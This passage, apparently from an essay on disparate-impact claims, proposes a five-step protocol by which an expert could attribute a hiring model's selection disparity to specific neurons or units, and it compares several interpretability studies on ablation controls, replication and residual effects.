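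A claimant who had named the behaviour "rejecting people with a career gap and no referral" could check whether the second version still does this. If unit 40 now produces that behaviour, the same practice continues in a different part of the model, just as Duke Power's diploma requirement would have remained the same practice if the company had moved it to another page of its handbook.

This approach works only if the two units do the same thing. The expert has to test both on the same applicants and show that they reject the same kinds of people. The vendor must also have kept the old versions of the network, because the expert cannot disable part of a version that no longer exists.

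### A protocol for a convincing attribution

An expert could combine these tests into five steps:

1. Fix the disparity measure and the population before examining the model. An example is the difference in pass rates among everyone who applied for accounting jobs in 2025. The expert should also choose the search settings in advance.
2. Change the named part and run the model again on that population.
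3. Make the same change to many random parts of equal size.
4. Repeat the search and the intervention with different random seeds, and on every version that the employer used during the claim period.
5. Report the disparity that remains, together with the overall pass rate and the model's accuracy in predicting job performance.

The first step prevents an expert from trying many measures and settings and reporting only the most impressive result. Mahale suggests that analysts go further by listing every reasonable combination of settings, running them all and reporting how many support the same claim. In that study, the most common claim reached only 41% agreement, below the 80% required by the loosest standard.

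For the second step, the choice of replacement value matters. Yavuz found 12 neurons in a small model that seemed important for answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. However, replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other questions had almost no effect either. Those values hardly changed between questions, so the neurons probably supplied something the model needed for any answer.

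An expert examining a hiring model could make the same mistake by disabling neurons that every decision depends on. Replacing those neurons' values with their values for other applicants would help reveal the mistake.

The third step shows whether the named part is special. A part with no special role would have only a 1 in 100 chance of having a larger effect than all of 99 random parts. Yavuz compared each group with a single random one, which is enough to show a large difference but not to estimate a probability. Wang and Veitch used 16 random sets, and their experiment also shows that the comparison can mislead if the edit suits the chosen part better than the random ones.

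All the studies in the table changed internal parts, but they met the other requirements unevenly.

| Study | Comparison with other parts | Other models or versions | Effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Other layers | A second model | Success of each edit |
| Wang and Veitch | Random heads | One model | Truthfulness after each edit |
| Yavuz | Random neurons | Three model families | Answers that did not change |
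| Chandna and colleagues | None reported | Three models, with the search repeated after fine-tuning | Percentage change in bias |
| Shan and Mueller | Features chosen by other methods | A smaller model and a second prompt format | Stereotype scores before and after |

Yavuz wrote down the definitions and decision rules before each stage, and Mahale registered the whole analysis in advance, but neither studied a difference between groups. Only Chandna and colleagues repeated their search after further training, and they did not report whether disabling the original connections still reduced the bias in the new versions.

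None of these five studies measured a difference in selection rates between groups of real applicants. Karvonen and Marks came closer by using real CVs and reporting the remaining gap in interview rates, but they varied only the signals of race and gender in those CVs, and they applied their edit at every layer.

The fifth step can change how a result is interpreted. Shan and Mueller's best result for race was a 34% reduction in stereotypes, which left about two-thirds of the original score. The same proportional reduction would lower the firm's disparity from 30 points to about 20. The expert could then say that the named part contributed to the disparity, but most of the disparity would remain unexplained.

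Most of this protocol requires no retraining. If a network screened 10,000 applicants, testing the named part and 99 random parts would take a million runs, which is practical for many models. Getting access to the applicants' records and the weights of every version is harder.
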